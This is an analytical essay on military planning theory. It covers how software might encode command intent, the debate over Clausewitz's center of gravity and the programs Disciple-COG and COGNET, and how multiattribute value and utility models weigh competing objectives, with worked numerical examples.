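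Hieb and Schade (2007) observed that there was still no well-established method of modeling command intent. They wanted orders in Battle Management Language to be unambiguous enough for automatic processing but expressive enough to convey a commander's goals and concept of operations. The right amount of detail depends on the recipient, since a trained officer may need only the name of a task, while a robot that can't plan may need every movement specified. Much of the practical work, such as *BML-enabling national C2 systems for coupling to Simulation* (de Reus, de Krom and colleagues, 2008), concerned simulations, where a unit can start moving without any information about the purpose of its orders.

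### Plans and surroundings as linked facts

Thompson had found no software in use that connected air missions to their objectives. In the second part of his 2013 article, he described a prototype that did. The prototype has one model of the plan and another of the operational environment. Both consist of facts in which a named relation joins two things, as in "the Eiffel Tower *is located in* Paris". The models share objects, so a target in the plan is also a building in the environment, with its own power supply and neighbors.

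The program then applies rules to derive new facts. In Thompson's example, site A depends critically on site B, and B on site C. If an attack disables C, the program infers that A and B are disabled too. It can also warn an analyst that a target is close to a hospital. When a strike report arrives, the program updates the target and the task it belongs to. Its display shows whether an analyst or the program made each assessment.

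The developers deliberately limited their first version to tactical assessment, which covers damage to targets and its effect on target systems. By the time Thompson wrote, they had extended the prototype to cover most of the Air Force's requirements for assessing whole operations, and they demonstrated it in October 2012. Thompson thought the approach could apply to any structured plan, including one for humanitarian aid. The environment model has categories for political, cultural and social factors.

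The example rule works better for stopping things than for bringing them about. A critical dependency is a necessary condition, so removing it is enough to stop whatever depends on it. If merchant ships depend on a clear channel, mining the channel stops them, but clearing it may not bring them back. A program given only some of the dependencies can still predict some failures correctly, but it needs all of them to predict a success. Military tasks are often meant to stop something, while political purposes such as restored trade usually require many things to work at once.

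The prototype also read free text, such as daily intelligence summaries, by splitting long sentences into short ones. In one of Thompson's examples, somebody sees civilians traveling to exchange weapons for cigarettes. The simplified version includes the statement that the civilians exchange weapons for cigarettes, but the original gave the exchange only as the purpose of the journey, and it may never have taken place.

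### Reading a commander's own words

Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, returned to the problem INSPECT's designers had avoided. They expect future planning systems to test many courses of action in a simulated war game and score each by how well it serves the commander's intent. Somebody currently has to program that intent by hand, which takes valuable time. They built a tool that starts from a freely written statement of intent instead.

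The tool analyzes the commander's language and grammar to find the relevant information. It then shows the commander its interpretation, partly in visual form, much as a subordinate explains an order back to the person who issued it in a back brief. It also derives a measure of effectiveness that a computer can calculate, so that a planner can compare courses of action.

Suppose a commander writes "seize the bridge before dawn with few casualties". Plan A has a 0.9 chance of success and would cause 12 casualties, while plan B has a 0.8 chance and would cause four. If the score is the chance of success minus *w* for each casualty, then A scores 0.9 − 12*w* and B scores 0.8 − 4*w*. B scores higher when *w* exceeds 0.0125, which means that avoiding one casualty is worth more than 1.25 percentage points in the chance of success. The commander's sentence doesn't contain *w*, so translating it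 into a score requires adding a value. If the back brief only repeats "few casualties", the commander will approve it without learning which value the program used.

Schadd and colleagues proposed a quantitative metric for how well software understands an intent. They also showed their results to platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade, who were pleasantly surprised by the tool's level of understanding and appreciated the feedback. This part of the test was qualitative, and a commander can like a summary that would lead to a bad plan. A platoon has only a few dozen soldiers, so its commander's intent is likely to concern nearby ground and visible enemies rather than the political aims of a war. The researchers call their metric a first step.

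### How often people act as intended

Software should be compared with human subordinates, who also misread intent. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, measured how often this happened in four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander issued an order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion had a week to write their own orders based on it, and then briefed them back.

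Shattuck next gave the company commanders two unexpected reports. In one, the company was blocked from completing its task but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had completed its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders separately described how they expected each company to respond.

*Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) recounts a study in which company commanders' responses matched the battalion commander's intent in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%. The researchers discounted six of those matches, which leaves 11, or 34%. In three of the six, the company commander had reached the expected answer by misreading the situation. In the other three, the battalion commander accepted the responses as "thinking along the right lines", although they differed substantially from what he or she had described.

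The company commanders had already given a back brief, so a successful back brief doesn't guarantee that a subordinate will act as intended when the plan fails. Time served under the battalion commander, which ranged from a week to 21 months, didn't seem to help either. Those who matched the intent referred to the written statement, while the others generally didn't. With only 32 responses from four battalions, the true rates could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

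Stewart objects to how Shattuck scored the responses. Shattuck mostly checked whether the subordinate chose the action the battalion commander expected, but other actions can also serve the commander's intent. For example, a company expected to hold a ridge might protect the same flank from a riverbank. Some of the 15 responses that didn't match may have served the intent in this way, so the 53% match rate may understate how well the officers understood their commanders.

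A machine planner needs *A*. A commander who knew the best response to every situation could list those responses and would not need to state an intent. A fair test of planning software would give it Shattuck's orders and both unexpected reports, then ask the battalion commanders whether each response was acceptable, rather than whether it matched the one they had in mind.

Written statements of commander's intent often omit the higher-level goals behind a mission. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Gary Klein examined 35 intent statements from US Army field exercises. Stewart reports that only eight gave those goals, while more than a third of the overall content described the plan, which already appeared elsewhere in the orders. Even perfect software could not have extracted the goals from the other 27 statements. Klein suspected that the exercises were partly responsible, because they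 didn't simulate the activity of higher headquarters.

Anti-goals, the outcomes a commander wants to avoid, were the rarest element in those statements. Australian officers in a later survey also rated them the least important of eight elements. That may be reasonable among people who share a profession and a legal code. The defense scientists Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann compare intent to an iceberg, with the explicit statement above the water and a much larger body of personal, military and cultural expectations below it. A captain told to stop traffic across a bridge probably understands that the army will need the bridge next week, but a machine planner may destroy it unless someone has specified that it must survive.

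### How far up the hierarchy the languages reach

Every rung of the strategies-to-tasks ladder has a verb and an object, so all of them fit INSPECT's basic pattern. They differ in what a program would need in order to test them:

| Objective | What a test would require |
|---|---|
| Destroy key hardened airbase-support facilities | A list of facilities and a damage threshold |
| Suppress enemy air-sortie generation | A count of enemy flights and an acceptable limit |
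| Attain air superiority | An agreed measure, such as the share of missions that enemy defenses spoil |
| Deter or defeat large-scale regional aggression | For deterrence, an estimate of whether the enemy would otherwise have attacked |
| Maintain survival | A decision about what has to survive |

The languages work best for the first two rows, where sensors or reports can supply most of the evidence. Air superiority can be specified using a measure that staff planners accept. Deterrence is much harder. A grammar can record it as an objective but doesn't make it testable, because a year without an attack looks the same whether the enemy was deterred or never meant to attack.

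A purpose is harder to encode than a task. Given the order "clear the outer channel so that the convoy can pass," a program can check whether the channel is clear. To act on the purpose, it also needs the assumption that the convoy will use that channel, other actions that could help the convoy, and limits on what it may do.

Programmers can store the assumption behind a task next to the task itself. When a report shows that the convoy has changed its route, the planner can drop the old task and search for another that gets the ships through. Language models have made it easier to translate prose into this form, but if an order omits an assumption, they can only guess it. Someone who knows why the commander wanted the channel cleared has to confirm the guess.

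## The disputed center of gravity and the programs that look for it

Someone has to decide that a missile battery is worth attacking before a squadron can be ordered to silence it. Under Western doctrine, staff planners should identify the enemy's center of gravity and work out how to undermine it. In the early 2000s, research teams in the United States and Australia built programs to help with this analysis, and each team first had to choose one of the rival definitions of the term.

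### What Clausewitz wrote

Clausewitz took the term "center of gravity" (*Schwerpunkt*) from mechanics. He also compared war to a wrestling match, and *Center of Gravity* (Fowler, 2002) connects the two images, because a wrestler looks for the single point at which a push will topple the opponent. The key phrase in *On War* is "ein Zentrum der Kraft und Bewegung". J.J. Graham translated it in 1873 as "a centre of power and movement". Michael Howard and Peter Paret, whose version US doctrine follows, made it "the hub of all power and movement", although the German phrase has no word for "all".

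In *Attacking Russia's Center of Gravity* (2026), Echevarria, a professor at the US Army War College, writes that *On War* contains two competing definitions of the center of gravity. In a chapter on defending a theater of operations, Clausewitz puts it wherever the mass is densest. In a later chapter on defeating a whole state, he calls it the hub on which everything depends. Echevarria thinks Clausewitz confused the center of gravity with the center of mass, as scientists of his time sometimes did.

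The two definitions give different centers of gravity at Waterloo in 1815. The densest mass was the Old Guard, which the French had concentrated for a late assault on the British lines. The hub was Napoleon, who had rallied some 200,000 troops within weeks of returning from exile. When the assault failed, Napoleon ordered the Guard's remaining battalions to cover his retreat and left for Paris.

Clausewitz also located the center of gravity of a popular uprising in its leaders and public opinion, that of a coalition in its members' common interests, and that of a state divided by factions in its capital. He advised readers to trace the enemy's power to as few centers as possible, ideally one, but gave no objective method for finding them.

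### How the term entered doctrine

The US Army introduced the concept in the 1986 edition of its main manual, *Operations*. The manual cited Clausewitz's hub but listed odd examples, including a supply base and the boundary between two large formations. Fowler objects that a boundary is only a useful place to attack, and that a supply base is something the force depends on. He reads Clausewitz as meaning that the center would be the force itself.

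The other services wrote definitions that suited their own ways of fighting. Fowler's survey of their manuals includes these:

| Manual | What counts as a center of gravity |
|---|---|
| Army, 1986 | A characteristic, capability or locality that gives a force its freedom of action, strength or will to fight |
| Marine Corps, 1989 | A critical vulnerability, and not a source of strength |
| Navy, 1994 | Something the enemy must have to continue, even if it is weak, such as a long supply line |
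| Air Force, 2000 | Several sets of targets, such as power generation, transport networks and command centers |

The Marine Corps reversed its position in 1997 and began to treat the center of gravity as a source of strength. Every service had to approve the joint manuals, and Fowler blames this for a joint definition vague enough to satisfy all of them.

The disagreement affected the 1991 Gulf War. *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy* (Echevarria, 2012) recounts that General Schwarzkopf named three Iraqi centers of gravity: Saddam Hussein, the Republican Guard, and the country's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. General Charles Horner, Schwarzkopf's air commander, named twelve, which were really sets of targets, ranging from the national leadership to railroads and ports.

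### Strange's chain

In 1996 Joe Strange, who taught at the Marine Corps War College, proposed a way to separate the center from the things around it. His chain has four links:

- The center of gravity is a primary source of moral or physical strength, power or resistance.
- A critical capability is a primary ability that makes something the center in a given situation.
- A critical requirement is a condition, resource or means that the capability needs to work fully.
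- A critical vulnerability is a requirement, or part of one, that is deficient or open to an attack with decisive results.

In the mined strait, a staff planner might name the coastal missile force as the center of gravity. Its critical capability is hitting ships in the channel. To do that, it needs launchers, missiles, trained crews and a radar picture. If the picture comes from a single poorly defended radar, that radar is a critical vulnerability. The planner's own force can then attack the radar instead of hunting for every launcher.

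The joint planning manual later adopted the chain, but not always coherently. Eikmeier (2016), in *Let's Fix or Kill the Center of Gravity Concept*, criticizes an example from the 2011 edition that names an enemy armored corps as the center of gravity and lists an "integrated air defense system" as its critical capability, although a system is a thing, not an ability. The example then lists the requirements of the air defenses and identifies the radars as the weak point. It never states what the corps is trying to do, so a reader can't tell whether losing the radars would stop the corps.

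Echevarria's more basic objection is that, in practice, planners often start with whatever capabilities affect their mission and work down the chain from there. That can be a sensible way to plan, but it finds what he calls a "center of critical capability", which may not be what holds the enemy together.

### Three camps

Eikmeier, a retired Army colonel who taught at the Command and General Staff College, divides participants in the debate into traditionalists, rejectionists and accommodators.

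The traditionalists, chiefly Echevarria, want to return to what Clausewitz meant. In 2004 he proposed defining centers of gravity as focal points that hold a system together, draw power from various sources, and give the system purpose and direction. He would look for one only if the aim is the enemy's complete defeat and the enemy is connected enough for a blow to one part to affect the rest. Eikmeier concedes that this approach may be closer to Clausewitz but thinks it excludes too many operations armed forces now conduct.

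The rejectionists would drop the concept of a center of gravity. Eikmeier's examples are Alex Ryan, of the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, who considered it too abstract to mean anything, and Mark Cancian, a Marine colonel who called centers of gravity a myth in 1998. Freedman takes a similar view and would have planners ask what position they want to reach. He argues that a society or an army that loses a key element may reorganize into something more robust instead of collapsing, and that armed forces can often achieve a limited political aim without defeating the enemy's forces. He also suspects that some planners start with the targets they can hit most effectively and then declare those targets the center of gravity.

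Accommodators such as Strange, Eikmeier and Milan Vego of the Naval War College want to repair the concept. Eikmeier defines the center as "the primary entity that inherently possesses the critical capabilities to achieve the objective." A planner finds it by asking what the objective is, what ability would achieve it, and who or what has that ability. The center performs the decisive action, while anything it uses up or relies on for support is a requirement. The center must also be tangible, so morale and public opinion can't qualify. Eikmeier compares this to traffic police, who say they target speeding but actually stop speeders.

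The accommodators have had the most influence on how planners work. CLAWS's *Centre of Gravity Analysis* (2026), a guide from an Indian army research center, describes the methods of Vego, Strange and Eikmeier as dominant and doesn't pick one as correct.

### Two definitions applied to Ukraine

Analysts have proposed many centers of gravity for Russia in its war against Ukraine, including the army, the public's tolerance of the regime, Ukraine's major cities and the Black Sea coast. In Military Strategy Magazine, Echevarria argues that the center is Vladimir Putin, or more precisely Putin's perceptions and thinking. Putin started the war and could stop it by negotiating. He has no obvious rival for control of the armed forces and controls the country's most powerful media.

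Eikmeier's questions lead elsewhere. Suppose Russia's objective is to take and hold Ukrainian territory. The necessary ability is seizing ground against resistance, and the army has it. Putin directs and supplies the army, which makes him a requirement, however essential. The two definitions also disagree about Ukraine:

| | Echevarria's answer | Eikmeier's test, applied to the same war |
|---|---|---|
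| Russia | Putin | The Russian army |
| Ukraine | President Zelensky at first, then Western support | The Ukrainian army, which uses Western support |

Eikmeier's answer depends on the wording of the objective. If Russia's objective is to keep fighting until Western governments lose interest, Putin may be the one who can achieve it. An article from NDU Press (2018), the US National Defense University's publisher, uses Eikmeier's phrase "primary entity" but allows a "strategic will" center at the national level, which sets policy, commands resources and inspires the will to fight. Putin also fits that description well. A coalition's cohesion can't qualify as a center because it isn't an entity, even though Clausewitz named common interests as a coalition's center.

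The practical difference is smaller than it looks in the table. Echevarria would make the war militarily unwinnable rather than rely on killing Putin, because a successor might continue it. That means stopping the Russian army anyway. He would also pressure the regime by bribing officials, playing institutions against one another and supporting resistance movements. Planners who had named the army as the center might never consider those measures.

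### Whether doctrine should keep the concept

Australia's armed forces reduced the emphasis on center of gravity analysis in 2019, so that their planning process would also suit operations without an opponent. A 2023 War College paper published on The Forge, an Australian military education site, found two definitions still in use. The joint manual had adopted a "primary entity" definition close to Eikmeier's, while the Army's tactical manual kept the older list of characteristics, capabilities and localities. The manuals required an analysis for the Australian force and another for each enemy course of action, even at the tactical level, where planners have the least time. British and US joint doctrine don't require the analysis at that level.

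The paper recommends dropping the analysis from tactical planning but keeping the concept at higher levels, partly because Australia's allies use it there. It also recommends that Australian doctrine state that an operation may have no enemy center of gravity, as the US joint manual already does for cases without a well-defined threat. Another paper on The Forge is more favorable and describes the chain in Australian doctrine, a version that Strange developed with Colonel Richard Iron, as familiar and robust.

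Mitchell would go further and stop requiring planners to name a center. He says they often fail to agree on one, eventually settle on something, and then ignore it in the plan. He thinks a single center could represent an army of Clausewitz's day, but not modern forces that also fight in the air, in space and in computer networks. He would keep the rest of Strange's chain and have planners list the enemy's capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities in each domain.

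Neither side has much evidence about results. Freedman had seen no evidence that the concept improved military operations, and Mitchell cites no campaign in which leaving it out produced a better plan. Echevarria notes that many historical studies have asked whether commanders applied the concept, but none has systematically tested its limits.

### How Disciple-COG tests a leader

George Mason University developed Disciple-COG, the American program, with the Army War College, which began using it in courses in 2001. *Collaborative Assistant for Rapid Knowledge Formation and Reasoning* (Tecuci 2004) describes a procedure that draws on Strange's work and on a method by Phillip Giles and Thomas Galvin of the War College.

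The user first describes a war by answering questions about its politics, armed forces, economy, geography and other factors. The program then proposes candidate centers of gravity from each side's elements of power, such as its government, military, people and economy. Finally, it eliminates any candidate that lacks a required capability.

Fowler demonstrates the program on the Korean War up to the Inchon landing of September 1950. The program listed nine candidates for the United Nations side, including President Truman, the US military, American public opinion and the will of the UN. To test the will of the UN, it prompted the user to name the member that had made the most important military contribution, which was the United States. It then prompted the user to say whether the United States had the will and the capability to achieve the goal alone, and eliminated the candidate based on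 the answers. The logic is clear, but whether Washington would have fought without UN backing is a historical judgment, and a user who disagreed could have kept the candidate.

The test of a national leader is more detailed. A leader must have seven capabilities, and the program checks what each one requires and whether any requirement is vulnerable. For example, one rule has the program look for a significant vulnerability in any security service that protects the leader.

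A reader can apply the same list by hand to Putin, using Echevarria's account of the war:

| Required capability | What Echevarria's account suggests |
|---|---|
| Be protected | Yes; Putin has an extensive security apparatus |
| Stay informed | Doubtful in 2022, when Moscow's planners underestimated Ukrainian resistance |
| Communicate | Yes, through the media he controls |
| Be influential | Yes; he has no obvious rival for control of the military |
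| Be a driving force | Yes; he began the war and could end it |
| Have support | Mostly; the public supports the army, but about two-thirds want peace talks |
| Be irreplaceable | Unclear; a successor might continue the war |

The result could depend on what "irreplaceable" means in the last row. If it means that the war would end without Putin, he may fail the test, and the program would rule out the person Echevarria considers the center of gravity. If it means that nobody else has Putin's hold over the Russian state, he passes. Somebody has to choose a reading before the program can apply it consistently.

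### What the classroom experiments measured

In a course on center of gravity analysis, students at the Army War College used Disciple-COG to help them study particular wars. In a course on military uses of artificial intelligence, students taught their own copies of the program by working through examples, from which it derived general rules.

Fowler, an Army officer studying at the college, reports on an exercise covering seven historical campaigns. The program cut the pool of strategic candidates by half, leaving two or three in each campaign, and an officer chose among them using experience and intuition. Participants liked having a methodical process and said it saved time. Fowler's adviser had helped develop the program, and Fowler doesn't report whether the program eliminated the right candidates.

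Over three years, 38 officers took the course in which students taught the program. At the end, 30 of them agreed or strongly agreed that a subject expert could use it to build a working assistant with limited help from a knowledge engineer, a specialist in putting expertise into software. Seven were neutral and one disagreed. They were judging how easy the program was to teach, not whether its analyses were correct.

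The largest experiment took place in spring 2003. The program could already identify leaders as candidates but could not yet test them. Thirteen experts worked in five teams, and each team taught its copy of the program about one or two of the required capabilities. The cases were Iraq in 2003, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the war on terror. The teams spent an average of five hours and 28 minutes on the training and produced about 3.5 rules an hour.

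A knowledge engineer then merged the five copies. Of the 99 new rules, the engineer deleted four, refined 12 and left 83 unchanged. The teams tested the merged program on a new case, North Korea in 2003, and judged 98.15% of its reasoning steps correct.

That is an impressive figure for a few hours of teaching, but each team judged only the steps that concerned the capabilities it had taught, so the figure measures how well the program reproduced the teams' own reasoning in a new case. Officers from a different camp might have rejected the same steps. Small errors also compound, as they do in a ladder of objectives. An analysis of 30 independent steps would be free of errors only about 57% of the time.

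The experts also relied on earlier work by a knowledge engineer, who identified the concepts the tests would need with their help and prepared a general model of how experts reason about the problem. Tecuci reports that even with that model, experts had difficulty putting their reasoning into words.

### How COGNET ranks targets

Disciple-COG helps planners choose a center of gravity. COGNET, developed by Australia's defense research organization, takes a center they have already chosen and estimates which attacks would weaken it most. *The Centre of Gravity Network Effects Tool* (Falzon and Priest, 2004) took its definition of a center from the Australian doctrine of the time, which allowed it to be a characteristic, a capability or a locality.

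COGNET represents Strange's chain as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Requirements are at the bottom, capabilities in the middle, and the center of gravity at the top. Each node in the diagram has two or more possible states, such as strong and weak, and a table that gives the probability of each state for every combination of its direct causes' states.

In a planning course, students used COGNET to analyze a fictional threat to invade an ally's island. They identified the enemy's ability to project force as its center of gravity. Fuel had a large effect on that ability because many paths led from fuel to the top of the network.

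A network with three nodes is enough to follow the calculation. Suppose that air transport depends on fuel, that force projection depends on air transport, and that experts supply these invented probabilities:

| If this is true | Then this is strong | With probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel is strong | Air transport | 0.9 |
| Fuel is weak | Air transport | 0.3 |
| Air transport is strong | Force projection | 0.8 |
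| Air transport is weak | Force projection | 0.2 |

With strong fuel supplies, the probability that force projection is strong is:

(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74

If an attack makes the fuel supply weak, it becomes:

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.38

COGNET reports the drop as a share of the starting value:

(0.74 − 0.38) / 0.74 ≈ 49%

The program repeats the calculation for each requirement the planner selects, keeping the others at full strength, and sorts the results. The planner can also test combinations. For example, attacking both fighter aircraft and their pilots may achieve little more than attacking either alone, since neither is useful without the other.

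The ranking is sensitive to the experts' estimates. Suppose another expert thinks the enemy has hidden fuel reserves and raises the second probability in the table from 0.3 to 0.6. Force projection then stays strong with probability 0.56 after the attack, and fuel's impact falls from 49% to 24%. A radar whose impact stayed at 35% would now rank above fuel instead of below it.

Falzon and Priest relied entirely on expert judgment for these numbers because they had no suitable historical data. The workload grows quickly with the number of causes, and a node with six direct causes of two states each needs a table covering 64 combinations. COGNET therefore has experts assess each cause separately and rate its relative importance, then fills in the table with a weighted average.

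Averages can produce absurd results when one cause is indispensable. Suppose fuel and pilots count equally toward whether fighters can fly, and each contributes 0.9 when strong and 0.1 when weak. With good pilots and no fuel, the average gives the fighters a 0.5 chance of being strong. The user can prevent this by marking fuel as critical, which makes the fighters weak whenever fuel is weak, but the user has to know which causes to mark.

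COGNET also has a procedure for checking the model. The user examines a node and its direct causes, compares the calculated impacts with their own judgment, and adjusts the numbers until satisfied. This can catch typing errors and contradictions, but not a mistaken belief about the enemy, because the user is checking the model against their own beliefs.

COGNET also leaves out the enemy's response. Bayesian networks don't allow loops, so a fuel shortage can weaken air transport, but the enemy can't then ration fuel and restore its flights within the same network. Programmers could add a copy of the network for each later stage, with the enemy's possible responses in between. Without something like that, COGNET doesn't address Freedman's objection that enemies reorganize.

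Falzon and Priest tried the tool with students during week-long planning exercises. They observed that it reminded students to connect their analysis of enemy capabilities to the courses of action they were developing. They don't report whether the resulting plans were better.

### Whether the programs settled the dispute

Both programs take a disputed definition as given. In COGNET's island example, the center is a capability, the ability to project force. This fits the Australian doctrine of 2002 but fails Eikmeier's test, under which the center would be whatever projects the force, such as an invasion fleet. It also fails the definition that Australia's joint manual has since adopted. Disciple-COG accepts the will of a people as a candidate, which Eikmeier would rule out as intangible. Changing the definition would therefore change what the programs find, and neither program can determine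 which definition is best.

The programs could still make arguments about the center more orderly. Echevarria quotes officers who complained that planning teams spend hours or days on the question and that the "strongest personality" usually wins. A program that presents every team with the same questions and records the answers would show where two teams disagree. They might find that they agree about Putin's power and disagree only about whether a successor would continue the war. A useful experiment, which neither Fowler nor Tecuci reports, would give several teams the same war, let half of them use the program, and compare how often the teams in each half agree.

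Defining the center of gravity as whatever the opponent can't do without may not let programmers avoid the dispute, because several things can fit that definition at once. In the port problem, a force had to move 300 tons of supplies by truck and train. Destroying the trucks, the fuel or the depot's supplies would make the task impossible, so all three would qualify. The train would not, because the trucks can do the whole job alone. If the force had a second convoy, neither convoy would qualify by itself.

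Under Eikmeier's test, the trucks would be the center of gravity, since they do the moving. The enemy can choose a target without that label, but it needs to know how much each attack would reduce the chance of 300 tons reaching the port and what resources the attack would use up.

A network like COGNET's can help with that if planners put the opponent's objective at the top instead of a center of gravity. For the strait, the top node would be "the strait stays closed", with the missile force, the minelayers and the leadership among its causes. This is close to Mitchell's proposal to keep Strange's chain without naming a center. The experts would first have to establish what the opponent is trying to achieve, which the 2011 manual left out of its example. They would still have to estimate the probabilities.

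## Weighing objectives with value and utility models

A machine planner told only to reopen the strait could return a plan that would kill any number of people. Political leaders usually care about several things, such as trade, lives and keeping other countries out of the war, and few plans are best for all of them. Decision analysts have a standard method for combining several objectives into one number, which a planner could use as its objective function. To apply the method, somebody has to decide how much of one objective to give up for a given gain in another.

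### Values before options

Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, called his approach value-focused thinking in a 1992 book. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he complains that people usually start with the available options and only then look for criteria to judge them. He considers this backward, because options matter only as means to what people value. In *Making Value-Focused Decisions* (2020), Keeney has people state the decision they face, identify their values, and then create alternatives.

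Staff planners who start from options might compare two strike plans the air staff has already written. If they start instead from the leaders' goal, which is trade, they might also consider having a government insure the ships.

Lindblom's objection to Lykke's model applies here too, since people find out what they value partly by comparing policies. Keeney partly addresses it by recommending that people move back and forth between values and alternatives. People can also compare options without thinking enough about their values. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research suggesting that people who haven't examined their objectives may solve the wrong problem, and that firms often judge strategies by too few criteria.

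Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which people care about for their own sake, from means objectives. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, gives the example of a pipeline. Its operators want fewer accidents because accidents can kill people, damage the environment and interrupt revenue. An analyst who scores accidents as well as those consequences counts the same harm twice.

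In the strait, destroying the missile batteries is a means objective. If staff planners score it alongside trade, a strike plan gets credit once for destroying the batteries and again for the ships that sail as a result. Most rungs of RAND's ladder are means objectives, so adding up scores from several rungs would also double-count benefits.

### One number from three objectives

Suppose the force can either strike the batteries and sweep the mines, or leave the batteries alone and escort convoys. Analysts choose a measure for each objective, set its worst and best levels, and convert each result to a score from 0 to 100. With invented figures, and scores that rise in a straight line from worst to best:

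| Objective | Worst to best | Strike | Escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade: share of normal traffic over the next year | 20% to 100% | 92% (score 90) | 60% (score 50) |
| Lives lost | 200 to 0 | 120 (score 40) | 40 (score 80) |
| Other countries that join the war | 4 to 0 | 2 (score 50) | 1 (score 75) |

The additive value function multiplies each score *v* by a weight *w* and adds the results. The weights sum to 1:

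*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃

With weights of 0.5 for trade, 0.3 for lives and 0.2 for other countries, strike wins:

strike: 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 67

escort: 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 75 = 64

If leaders move 0.05 from trade to lives, escort wins:

strike: 0.45 × 90 + 0.35 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 64.5

escort: 0.45 × 50 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.2 × 75 = 65.5

Few leaders could say whether trade should have a weight of 0.5 or 0.45. The plans tie at a weight of 0.4625, where one percentage point of normal traffic is worth about 3.4 lives. Leaders may find that comparison repugnant, but they can learn more about the choice from it than from the weights.

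Ranking the objectives isn't enough to choose between strike and escort. If leaders say only that trade matters at least as much as lives, and lives at least as much as the number of countries, then equal weights also fit the ranking, and they give strike 60 and escort 68.

### What a weight means

Analysts often set weights by asking how important each objective is. *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) argues that this question is poorly defined, because a weight must also reflect how far the results can vary. The paper quotes an analyst who used car prices to explain this to Marines. Price may matter greatly to a buyer, but it deserves little weight if the cars' prices are all within $100 of one another.

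In swing weighting, leaders compare the objectives over their ranges, from worst level to best. They imagine every objective at its worst level, with 20% of normal traffic, 200 dead and four more countries at war. They then choose which objective they would first raise, or "swing", to its best level. If they choose trade, it gets the largest weight. If saving all 200 lives would be worth three-fifths as much to them as restoring full trade, lives get three-fifths of trade's weight, as in the 0.5 and 0.3 above.

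Ignoring the range of a scale can reverse a ranking. Suppose a staff planner resets the scale for lives to run from 120 to 40, since every plan under consideration falls within those figures. Strike now scores 0 on lives and escort scores 100. If the weights stay the same, strike drops to 55 and escort rises to 70, although nobody's preferences have changed. The new scale covers 80 lives instead of 200, so the weight on lives should shrink to two-fifths of its old size relative to the other weights, which puts strike back in the lead. Software that rescales its measures whenever a new plan arrives could easily make this mistake.

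### When a sum is the wrong form

*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) explains that an additive function can represent preferences over three or more objectives only if the objectives are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-offs among any group of them don't depend on the levels of the rest. Leaders' preferences meet this condition if they would accept the same number of deaths for a given increase in traffic through the strait whether one other country joins the war or four do. The condition fails if a wider war would wreck the ports the ships are sailing to, because the traffic would then be worth less.

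Independence alone doesn't justify the usual practice of scoring each objective separately. In Smith and Dyer's example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a function of annual consumption. These preferences are independent, and an additive function exists because the logarithm of a product is a sum. If asked for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally answer 0.6, but the halfway point in the correct additive function is about 0.45. An analyst who adds up scores based on the natural answers can therefore rank options in the wrong order.

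The same thing could happen in the strait. Suppose the benefit of a plan is the share of ships that can pass multiplied by the share of their cargo that the ports can unload. One plan lets every ship through but leaves the ports able to unload only 20% of the cargo. Another lets half the ships through and leaves the ports able to unload half of their cargo. The products are 0.2 and 0.25, so the second plan delivers more, but the first scores higher on an equally weighted sum, 0.6 to 0.5. Here the analyst can replace both measures with the fundamental objective they serve, cargo delivered. The analyst can't do this when leaders value two aims for their own sake and each makes the other worth more.

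Risk complicates the choice further. A value function ranks outcomes that are certain, while a utility function ranks gambles, and the planner picks the plan with the highest expected utility. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives general forms for such functions and shows that the additive one is a special case. The multiplicative form for two objectives is:

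*U* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)*u*₁*u*₂

Each *u* runs from 0 to 1, and *k*₁ is the utility of achieving the first objective fully while the second is at its worst. The form is valid if leaders' attitude to gambles on either objective doesn't depend on the level of the other. The last term is what achieving both together adds or takes away.

Suppose leaders want to open the strait and to keep the war from spreading. Plan C has an even chance of achieving both aims or neither. Plan D is certain to achieve exactly one, with an even chance of which. Their expected utilities are:

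| *k*₁ and *k*₂ | Plan C | Plan D | What the leaders think |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | The value of each aim is separate (the additive case) |
| 0.3 each | 0.5 | 0.3 | Either aim is worth little without the other |
| 0.7 each | 0.5 | 0.7 | Either aim alone is most of what they want |

An additive function can't separate these plans, even though one of them risks total failure. With more objectives, the multiplicative form becomes:

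1 + *kU* = (1 + *kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *kk*₂*u*₂)(1 + *kk*₃*u*₃) …

Because the single constant *k* governs every interaction, the model can't describe leaders for whom trade and a contained war reinforce each other while two other aims are substitutes. Analysts could give every combination of objectives its own term, but ten objectives would require 1,023 terms.

### The Air Force's 134 measures

In 1995 the Air Force's chief of staff ordered a study of what the United States would need to dominate air and space 30 years later. More than 200 military experts took part, according to *Foundations 2025* (Parnell et al., 1998), which used an additive model to compare 43 proposed systems, including reconnaissance drones, space-based lasers and "attack microbots".

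*An Operational Analysis for Air Force 2025* (Jackson, Jones and Lehmkuhl, 1996) explains that the analysts first looked for a ready-made set of objectives in official documents, but found that the president's National Security Strategy was too general and that the categories in several other documents overlapped. They also ruled out strategies-to-tasks, because it must start from a known strategy. Instead they asked the study's writing teams what a future air force would have to do, collected 109 tasks, and grouped them under three functions called awareness, reach and power.

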